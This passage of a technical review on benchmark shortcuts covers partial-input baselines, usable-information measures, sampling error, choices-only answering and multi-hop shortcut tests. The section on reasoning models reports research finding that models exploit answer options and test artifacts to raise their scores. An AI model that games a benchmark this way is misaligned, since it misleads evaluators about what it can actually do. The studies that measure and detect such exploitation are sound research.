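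The two entropies measure how surprising the correct answer is, on average, to the best model in the set, with and without the input. Usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is the entropy without the input minus the entropy with it, which is the number of bits by which the input reduces that surprise. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. It is zero if the input and the answer are unrelated, and never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that any model in the set can be swapped for one that ignores the input. In an audit, $X$ is the partial input, such as a hypothesis without its premise, and the designer hopes for a value near zero.

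Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single questions. They fine-tune one copy of a model, $g'$, on the inputs and answers, and another, $g$, on the same answers with every input replaced by an empty string, so that it learns only how common each answer is. For a held-out question, the pointwise information (PVI) is

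$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

and the average over all held-out questions estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}$. In a made-up example, a hypothesis-only model labels four sentences. The three labels are equally common, so $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3.

| Sentence | Probability given to the correct label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
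| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −1.74 |
| Average | | 0.24 |

The model ranks the correct label first for three of the four sentences, so its accuracy is 75%. The fourth has a negative PVI, which means the model would have done better by ignoring the sentence. If the model had given that sentence's correct label a probability of 0.01, its accuracy would still be 75%, but the average PVI would fall to −0.59 bits.

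Confident mistakes like this one make the estimate sensitive to overtraining. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs. By the tenth, the estimated usable information was at its lowest for all four, while test accuracy had fallen only slightly. A designer who trains for too long could conclude from a low estimate that a partial input is harmless, even though a model trained on it still scores well above the baseline accuracy.

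On SNLI, the hypothesis alone gave BERT an average of 0.55 to 0.59 bits, depending on the label, compared with 1.06 to 1.31 bits for both sentences. The premise alone gave almost nothing, as expected, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. By this measure, the hypothesis alone provides about half the information BERT can extract from the pair.

Bits can also be used to check the solve-or-guess assumption. Under that assumption, BERT's hypothesis-only accuracy of about 70% means that it solves 55% of the questions and guesses the rest. If it gave the right label a probability of 1 on the solved questions and each label a probability of 1/3 on the others, it would extract 55% of the available 1.58 bits, or 0.87 bits per question. The measured average is 0.57, which suggests that BERT often favours the right label with a probability below 1, though badly calibrated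 probabilities would also lower the figure.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the common scale in bits as the framework's key strength. If each position is equally likely to be right, a two-option question can yield at most 1 bit on average and a ten-option question 3.3, so comparing benchmarks in bits needs some care. Dividing by $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the partial input removes, which is easier to compare.

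Designers also need to decide how many bits are too many. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns the measure into pass/fail tests with a tolerance of 0.01 bits, because an estimate can be slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero. One test hides every word of an SNLI pair except those that the premise and hypothesis share. The shared words gave T5-base 0.289 bits, compared with 0.969 for the full pair, so the dataset clearly failed.

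Another result depended on the tolerance. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text gave 0.649 bits and a list of offensive words alone gave 0.563. The test of whether the rest of the text adds anything passed at a tolerance of 0.01 and failed at 0.1.

### Sampling error

A probe's accuracy on $n$ held-out questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

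If Chandak and colleagues split TruthfulQA v2 in half, as they did with benchmarks that had no training split, the 83% comes from about 395 questions. The standard error is then 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 79.3% to 86.7%. The corresponding lower bound on the total variation distance is 0.66, but it could be as low as 0.59. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

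The standard error of a gain over zero-shot should be calculated from the differences on individual questions, because both scores come from the same questions. In the earlier ten-question example about chairs and walls, training raised the average by 21 points, with a standard error of 8. Ten questions are too few for a reliable standard error, but the example shows how uncertain a large gain can be.

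A designer needs an interval when the claim extends beyond the questions in the released test set, to the process that produced them or to a future edition. If the claim is only about those questions and cross-validation has scored all of them, no interval is needed because there is no larger population to sample from. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction for their pass/fail tests.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for usable information. If the natural logarithm of every probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ from $n$ examples satisfies

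$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the models in $\mathcal{V}$ can fit random noise, so a more flexible set of models needs more data. The bound is too loose to be useful for most benchmarks. With 1,000 questions, no predicted probability below 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone allows an error of about one bit, which is half the two-bit maximum for a four-option answer.

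Trying several probes and reporting the best score introduces another error, this time upwards. If ten probes were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. Probes scored on the same questions tend to have positively correlated errors, so the real excess is usually smaller. A designer can avoid this bias by choosing the probe on one part of the data and reporting its score on another.

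### Training data and folds

Too little training data lowers the estimate, since a probe can't learn a pattern from only a few examples. Each copy of the probe trains on 80% of the questions in five-fold cross-validation and on 50% in a half split. To check whether more data would raise the estimate, a designer can train the probe on a quarter, a half and then all of the available examples. If the held-out score is still rising when the probe trains on all of them, a developer with more questions from the same source could reach a higher score.

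Questions that share a scene raise the estimate when random assignment puts them in different folds. This is why the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when each room's questions were kept together. Both figures are valid, but the 43.0% estimates what someone can exploit with access to other questions about the same rooms. The 38.8% is closer to what carries over to new rooms, and so to what a developer could learn by generating fresh training questions. Shared scenes also widen the confidence interval, because 20 questions about one room provide less information than 20 about different rooms.

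Features that leak the held-out answer are a mistake. Suppose a question offers a chair, a table, a lamp and a sofa, which were correct 12, 7, 5 and 3 times in the training folds. Giving the forest all four counts is fair, but if it also gets the count for the correct option, 5, it can match that number to the lamp and find the answer without relying on any pattern in the data.

The label-permutation check that Brown and colleagues suggest would detect this, because shuffling the held-out answers would change the 5 for many questions but not the four fair counts. The check can't detect shared scenes, because shuffling the held-out answers doesn't change the training answers about a room. A designer therefore needs both the check and the grouped folds.

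### Scoring rules and rerun noise

Under some scoring rules, a probe can gain points just by learning how to reply, as the CV-Bench results showed. Suppose a model answers four-option questions zero-shot, and the scoring program can't read 20% of its replies. Counting those replies as wrong, rather than as random guesses, lowers the model's expected score by 5 points. Training that only taught the model to reply with a letter would then raise its score by 5 points, even with no shortcut in the data.

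The result also varies randomly with the assignment to folds, the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters. A confidence interval based on the number of questions does not account for this variation. Repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds shows how large it is.

Scores for individual questions are least stable when a dataset contains little usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the PVI values that different models, given the full input, produced for the same examples. The correlation between models was above 0.80 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a grammaticality dataset with less usable information. They expect it to approach zero on a dataset with no usable information. A ranking of the "most exploitable" questions in a benchmark with few shortcuts may therefore be mostly noise.

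### Two versions of the same stress test

Brown and colleagues published two sets of results for the Test-set Stress-Test, and the gains were much larger in the first version than in the revision.

| Benchmark | First version: zero-shot → trained | Gain | Revision: zero-shot → trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1 → 73.4 | +33.3 | 47.3 → 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 → 56.4 | +31.4 | 24.7 → 42.7 | +17.9 |
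| MMMU | 34.9 → 43.5 | +8.6 | 34.2 → 33.6 | −0.7 |
| VideoMME | 35.3 → 41.7 | +6.4 | 29.2 → 33.4 | +4.1 |

Several settings differed. The LoRA rank in this table sets how many parameters the fine-tuning can adjust.

| Setting | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 8 |
| Passes through the training folds | 3 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice score | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option |
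| VSI-Bench questions | 3,056 | 5,130 |

Two comparisons within the revision isolate the effect of a scoring choice. On CV-Bench, the gain is 18.4 points if unreadable zero-shot replies get no credit, still well below 33.3. On MMMU, the gain measured by accuracy is +5.4, fairly close to the first version's +8.6. The other settings changed together, so the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

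The random forest's scores also changed, from 75.5% to 56.1% on CV-Bench and from 43.5% to 43.0% on VSI-Bench. The forest does not use a language model, so the switch from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2 and the shorter training can't explain its drop on CV-Bench.

More adjustable parameters and more training can make a probe stronger. If nothing leaks between folds, the higher held-out accuracy is the tighter lower bound, so the smaller gains are not more accurate just because they are more recent. The lower-bound argument fails only when a probe had access to information it should not have.

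In both versions, the two benchmarks built from templates, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, show far larger gains than MMMU and VideoMME. The order within each pair is less stable. CV-Bench's gain was larger than VSI-Bench's in the first version but is smaller in the revision, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is easier to exploit.

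## Why a high estimate does not prove that models cheat

A high estimate means that a model could exploit shortcuts in the benchmark, but models that see the whole question may have earned their published scores without doing so. Suppose a probe gets 60 of 100 questions right from the answer options alone, and a model that sees the whole question gets 80. Both must get at least 40 of the same questions right, even if the model never uses the probe's shortcut, so the overlap is not evidence of cheating. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether the model cheated either. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) point out in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* that a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it has it.

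### Working out the question from the options

A model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, along with a few solved examples. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 points. The researchers then tested three explanations for this result.

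To test whether the models had memorised the answers, researchers showed them each question with the options blank, missing or all replaced by the correct one. A model could then give the right letter only by remembering it. The models almost never beat the baseline, which makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model that remembered the answer's wording and not its letter would also have failed.

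Another possible explanation was that single options contain clues, such as the word "always". To test this, the models were made to judge each option true or false on its own. If a model called three options true and one of them was correct, it earned a third of a point, as if it had guessed among the three. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the models' accuracy with all the options visible, so the models must also have compared the options with each other.

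To test the third explanation, the researchers had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. Models did worse in 11 of 12 cases when given an unrelated question instead, so the invented questions were useful. The researchers also read a sample of the questions Llama 2 invented for ARC. In 43 cases, the model answered correctly after inventing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the models' success without it, but not all.

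Newer models seem to be better at this. In their later study of twelve language models, Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of reasoning that three of the models wrote while answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. Guessed questions matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when the model chose the right answer, and 9% and 13% of the time when it chose the wrong one.

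Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers checked that another model could predict the answers from the reasoning, and that the reasoning mentioned cues they had planted in the options. They still treat the reasoning as soft evidence.

One of their examples shows a real shortcut. The question is which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which is wrong.

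### BenchMarker's test for shortcuts

BenchMarker, the auditing tool from Balepur and colleagues, applies this distinction to whole benchmarks. Three strong models try to answer each question from the options alone, then guess what the question was. A language model compares each guess with the original question, and the tool does not count a match as a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% remained after matches were excluded.

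The researchers tested judges against human labels for 271 questions. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the labels 82% of the time, while labelling every question as free of shortcuts would have agreed 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the human labellers only decided whether two questions meant the same thing, so the judge's agreement with them supports its comparisons, not the assumption that a matching question means the model answered legitimately.

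That assumption can fail in both directions. A model may choose the odd one out and then write a plausible question to go with it. This is easy in TruthfulQA, where a model can guess the question from an option about swallowed watermelon seeds. The six-feature classifier from Namjoo and colleagues can't infer a question, yet it judged 68.9% of the answers correctly in the two-option version. So the 6% can't be the share of TruthfulQA questions that a shortcut can solve. In the other direction, a model may know that three options are false and choose the fourth without working out the question. BenchMarker would count that as a shortcut, although the model used knowledge that the benchmark may be meant to test.

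BenchMarker's results also give some evidence that models do not rely on these shortcuts. The ten current models tested should have scored higher on the flagged questions if they did, but averaged over the twelve benchmarks, they scored 73% on those questions and 77% on the rest. Removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking, but neither did removing the same number at random, so the unchanged ranking is weak evidence against reliance on shortcuts.

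### Knowing the answer without looking

Knowledge can also replace an image, which is probably why GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's 847 multiple-choice questions correctly when Brown and colleagues hid the images. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is for. If a developer quotes an MMMU score as evidence that a model can interpret diagrams and photographs, this result is a serious problem, because a model could get half the questions right without interpreting any. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model answers university-level questions that happen to come with pictures, knowledge is part of the skill, and answering from the text alone is no more cheating for a model than it would be for a chemistry student.

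Medical questions make the choice harder, because doctors are supposed to use the patient's history as well as the scan. Wang and colleagues argue that designers have to decide case by case. A chest tube in an X-ray may be the finding the question is about, or it may reveal the diagnosis by showing how doctors already treated the patient. An arrow on an image is acceptable in a test of assisted diagnosis but not in a test of whether a model can find the abnormality by itself.

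A high blind score also doesn't mean that the images are useless to the model. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 54.0% on medical questions without the images and 62.6% with them, a gain of 8.7 points. With the question text hidden, the models averaged 29.7% from the answer options alone and 43.8% when they also had the images, a gain of 14.1 points. The models could evidently get more from the images than the 8.7-point gain would imply, but the question text often supplied the same information. When either source is enough, we can't tell from these averages which one a model used.

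### Replacing the part that the probe never saw

Researchers can test how a model uses the full input by changing the part that the probe never saw. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took natural language inference examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the context so that a different label became correct. A model trained on the full input could switch to the new label despite the strong signal in the rest of the example, even though its training data contained the artifacts.

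That test needs hand-written edits. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right label becomes "neutral". They counted how often the model's prediction changed among examples it had first given a label other than "neutral". They did the same for other tasks, such as swapping the passage in reading comprehension. The table gives the range of results for their fine-tuned models.

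| Dataset | Part replaced | Predictions that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (language inference) | Premise | 97.0–100 |
| MultiNLI (language inference) | Premise | 46.9–81.8 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | One of the two sentences | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | Passage | 97.6–99.5 |
| VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | Photograph | 63.6–65.1 |
| VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | Question | 89.3–89.6 |

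On MultiNLI, the models kept their answer in 18% to 53% of cases after the premise had become irrelevant, which suggests that they use the hypothesis-only shortcut. On SQuAD 2.0, a partial-input model also did far better than the majority baseline, but the full-input models almost always responded when the passage changed. Across the datasets, models responded to changes in the rest of the input where the partial-input score was low, but also on some datasets where it was high.

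A model can pass this test merely by checking whether the premise and hypothesis share words, which is enough to detect that a random premise doesn't fit. The test also works only if the new pair is unrelated. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked.

How a model learns a task can also affect how much it relies on a shortcut. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI predictions when its prompt had no solved examples, but only 62.0% when the prompt had three examples of each label, even though its accuracy was higher with the examples.

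### The contrast set for multiple-choice questions

Balepur and Rudinger built a similar test for multiple-choice benchmarks in 2024. They searched 7,611 questions from six common-sense datasets and found 410 pairs (820 questions) in which each question's correct answer was also a wrong option for the other. They gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct for each question. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one of the two right.

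Twelve language models of the time often beat chance on the original questions when they saw only the options. Their ranking on the new set was almost the same as on the original, although any model that owed its high rank to this ability should have fallen. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. With twelve models and no ties, this means only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

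Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models ranked highly mainly because of choices-only shortcuts. The scores could still be inflated, because if every model gained ten points from the options, the ranking would stay the same. Comparing scores on the original and new questions wouldn't show whether this happened, because the original questions have up to eight options and the new ones have two.

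TruthfulQA's makers ran a simpler check when they replaced the original multiple-choice format with the two-option format. They expected capable models to score higher on the old format if models had been using the extra wrong options as clues. Nearly all the models scored higher on the new format. This is weak evidence that models weren't using those options as clues, because reducing the options to two raises the score from guessing to 50%, which could hide the loss of a useful clue.

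### Evidence from reasoning models

These checks used models that mostly answered at once. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to use the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. They measured exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

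where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with $k$ options visible and $A_{FT}$ is accuracy when the model has to write its own answer. This is how far the model exceeds the score it would get by solving the same questions as before and guessing on the rest. For a model that gets 60% in free text and 90% with four options, solving and guessing would give 70%, so $E$ is 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the answer options than without, and the gap was even wider for reasoning models. Choosing the option closest to an answer they had already worked out explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-text performance if a model did all its reasoning before it saw the options.

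Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. In a quarter of four-option questions, the statement replaced the right answer. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 reasoned about each question before seeing the options, but it chose the statement in only 58% of the cases where it was true. In most of the other cases, it chose a wrong option.

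This is good evidence that reasoning models use the options, but they may not be using artifacts. In an algebra problem, a model can substitute each option into the equation and keep the one that works. This may be a shortcut, because the model avoids deriving the answer, but it would work even with carefully written wrong options. The measure also depends on strict automatic grading of the free-text answers. If the program rejects a correct answer because of its form, $A_{FT}$ falls and exploitation looks larger.

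The results are consistent with those from the contrast set, because a model can read the question, as the contrast set requires, and still get much of its score from the options. More reasoning does not necessarily help a model answer from the options alone. When Balepur and colleagues raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy without the question rose only slightly.

### Editing a single cue

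The most direct test is to remove one suspected cue and leave everything else unchanged. Wang and colleagues did this for 306 medical questions in which the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. They used a language model to rewrite the options to remove the difference, keeping the question, image and correct answer. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations that received the full input fell by 6.6 points. It fell by 3.5 points when they reworded implausible options containing words like "never", and by 4.8 points when they removed phrases about location or direction that had set the correct option apart.

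The new errors occurred mostly where this explanation predicts. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. Part of the effect could still come from edits that made a wrong option more medically plausible. Experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edits valid, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These drops are much smaller than one might expect from the trained probe's scores. On MedThinkVQA, the probe that saw only the options scored almost 38 points above chance, and the correct option is the longest in 41.7% of the questions. If the length cue raised a model's accuracy on those questions by 6.6 points, it would add about 2.7 points to the model's overall score. The comparison is rough because the probe could combine many cues, but it illustrates that models can use a dataset's shortcuts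 much less than a trained probe does.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that models can mention a cue without depending on it much. When they erased arrows, circles and other marks from 200 medical images, some models that had often mentioned the marks in their explanations lost little accuracy. Others lost more, including GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to show that it used a shortcut.

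### Training on similar data

The Test-set Stress-Test trains its probe on correct answers that an honestly evaluated model never sees. The probe's score of 42.7 on VSI-Bench is therefore weak evidence about models whose developers have never used similar questions.

But many developers do train on similar questions, which added 18.8 points to LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score on VSI-Bench. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) apply the broader term "training on the test task" to any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

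They compared 56 base models (models without later fine-tuning) from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To separate this from the effect of scale, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the value of $C$ at which models start to beat chance, $r$ is chance accuracy and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

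The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. They also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning older models in this way. These models beat older models without this fine-tuning by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

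Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The newer models had apparently improved at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge.

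The extra training can change how models rank. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, none of the three families was ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later games did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

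This only partly supports the reply to the objection. Developers evidently prepare models for the kind of task in a benchmark, and this preparation can matter more than the differences between model families. But the extra training may have taught the models to answer with a letter, or improved their mathematics, without teaching them to use any artifact.

Preparing all models equally also makes a comparison fairer without making the scores more valid. If every developer fine-tuned on questions from VSI-Bench's templates, all the models could learn that the answer to a counting question is usually two. The ranking might then be fair, but every score would include points that a model could earn without watching the video.

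## Why a low estimate does not clear a benchmark

A benchmark may contain a shortcut even if a probe scores no better than the baseline. As Feng and colleagues point out, researchers had treated the failure of partial-input baselines as a sign that SQuAD was well constructed, and had labeled SNLI examples "hard" if a hypothesis-only model got them wrong. Feng and colleagues showed that this reasoning is weak, first with two datasets they built around an obvious shortcut and then with SNLI itself.

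### Two datasets that pass the test

The first dataset contains three copies of every SNLI example, one labelled "entailment", one "neutral" and one "contradiction". In each copy, the label's name replaces the premise. For example, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears three times, each with a different label as its premise. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence every time, so it gets one in three right on average. A model that is also given the premise can copy the label and score 100%.

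A premise-only baseline would expose this shortcut immediately, so Feng and colleagues designed the second dataset to pass both tests. They put one of three code words (A, C or E) in the premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
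| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A model that sees only A in the premise can't tell whether the hypothesis contains B, D or F, so all three labels remain equally likely. The same goes for a model that sees only the hypothesis. If $P$ and $H$ are the two code words, $Y$ is the label and the nine combinations are equally common, the information in bits is:

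$$I(Y;P) = I(Y;H) = 0 \qquad I(Y;P,H) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$$

When Feng and colleagues add the code words to real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only model can still use existing clues such as "nobody", but the code words don't help it. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which the nine combinations make up both the training set and the test set. A model given only one word of each pair scores at chance, even though it was trained on the test examples, while a model given both words scores 100%.

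### One noun from the premise

Real datasets don't contain planted code words, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural shortcut that needs both sentences. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. The same kind of model reached 88.28% with both full sentences. The gain of 4.5 points is about 15% of the 29.9% of examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. So a model can solve some of these "hard" examples with very little of the premise.

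One example has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy smiling at the camera. The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted entailment, but it correctly predicted contradiction when the word "camera" was added to its input. To see why, Feng and colleagues looked up the training examples that the model represented most similarly. Without the noun, these were mostly pairs in which a child really was crying. With it, they were pairs with a child smiling at a camera in the premise and someone crying in the hypothesis.

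Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because they think the extra noun is useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for another of their examples, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person who knew only that the scene included a train might reasonably lean towards entailment too. Some of the 4.5 points probably come from weak but legitimate evidence.

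### Limiting what a probe can do

Even a very strong probe can't find a shortcut that depends on information it isn't given. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that no text-only probe, including their own, can detect an artifact that involves the image. For example, if the object a question asks about were always the one nearest the centre of the photograph, a model could learn to look there, but a text-only probe would not detect that shortcut.

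Hiding each part of the input in turn would catch the label in the premise but not the code words. Giving the probe slightly more than it should need, as with the extra noun, can reveal some patterns that link the parts. A stronger probe can also help. BERT easily solved SWAG, whose designers had filtered it against weaker models. But Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every test worth running, because designers who could do so would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

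A probe that sees the full input may succeed by using the intended skill rather than a shortcut. Designers can avoid this by limiting what the probe can do with the input instead of what it sees. If a model can't connect two paragraphs, or follow events through a video, its success must come from something else.

### Questions that should need two paragraphs

HotpotQA is a dataset of about 113,000 questions, most of them written to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, a model receives those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tests a BERT model that processes each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model proposes an answer and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes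 from the paragraph with the lowest estimate.

This model cannot combine paragraphs, but it scored 67.08 on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. The best published model at the time scored 69.76, though on a separate test set. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was established to protect. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that they used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can pick out that paragraph without learning which animal the reserve protects.

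Min and colleagues then sorted 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other, by what they really required:

| What the question requires | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are too weak | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question was never a two-step one | 8 |
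| Unclear, because the answer key is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

People can use the same shortcut. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when one of the two they should have needed was missing. Questions that compare two things were harder to answer this way. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

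The researchers tried to fix the weak distractors by replacing them with ones that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. Its score fell to 46.84. After retraining on questions with distractors chosen the same way, the model scored 60.10, so the low score had mostly reflected unfamiliar distractors rather than the removal of the shortcut.

### Disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph model is one way to avoid combining facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test for such behaviour, which they call disconnected reasoning. The test works with any model, provided that the dataset marks which facts support each answer.

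One example question is "Which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began?" A model that connects the facts finds the year, 1947, and then looks for a country that became independent in that year. But a model can also pick India because only one paragraph gives a date for a country's independence. It can separately find the only paragraph about the start of the Cold War, and so appear to have identified both supporting facts without connecting them.

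The test works as follows for a question with context $C$ and supporting facts $F$:

1. Split $F$ into two non-empty parts, $F_1$ and $F_2$.
2. Run the model on the context without $F_2$, and again on the context without $F_1$.
3. Combine the two results without any further reasoning. For the answer, take the one in which the model is more confident. For the supporting facts, take everything that it selected in either run.
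4. If the combined result is correct, count the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning.

Two facts allow only one split. With more, there are $2^{|F|-1}-1$, and success on any one of them is enough.

To estimate how much of a model's score could come from disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of its normal score and its score on this test for each question, then average the results. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. Roughly the same number remained for a much simpler network, so most of XLNet's lead came from questions it could answer without connecting the facts. This method may underestimate how much a model connects facts if the model does so when it has them all but can also answer from one fact and its general knowledge.

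They estimated the dataset's cheatability by training XLNet directly on the reduced contexts, where it scored 59.8. They describe this as an upper estimate, but the single-paragraph BERT's score suggests that it is too low. That model takes its most confident answer from any paragraph, and every paragraph remains in at least one of the two reduced contexts. Combining its runs on the two reduced contexts therefore gives the same answer as running it on the full context, so all of its 67.08 points count as disconnected reasoning. The two experiments differ in model and training, but a score of 67 is clearly possible without connecting information across paragraphs.

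Trivedi and colleagues also added versions of each question with a supporting paragraph missing, to make the dataset harder to solve by shortcuts. The model had to recognise which versions had enough information, and got no credit for the answer if it misjudged any of them. XLNet's disconnected score fell from 59.8 to 40.7. Part of that drop may reflect the stricter scoring, because a model now has to get several things right to earn any points.

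### Four frames in a four-hour video

VSI-Super is a recent benchmark whose designers checked for shortcuts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cambrian-S* to test "spatial supersensing", their term for building and updating an internal model of a three-dimensional world from continuous video. For its recall task, they edited an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a room tour, then joined that clip to others to make videos lasting from ten minutes to four hours. The model has to choose the order in which the object appeared in four places.

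Before release, they ran an image-based model on the recall task under several conditions. Chance is 25%.

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 20.0 |
| The middle frame | 19.7 |
| 32 evenly spaced frames | 22.7 |
| Captions of those 32 frames | 9.6 |

None of these probes had much chance of finding a visual shortcut. Even the shortest videos have 600 frames at one per second, and only four of them show the teddy bear. A sample of 32 frames would include 0.2 of those four on average, so the model usually received no frame with the teddy bear in it.

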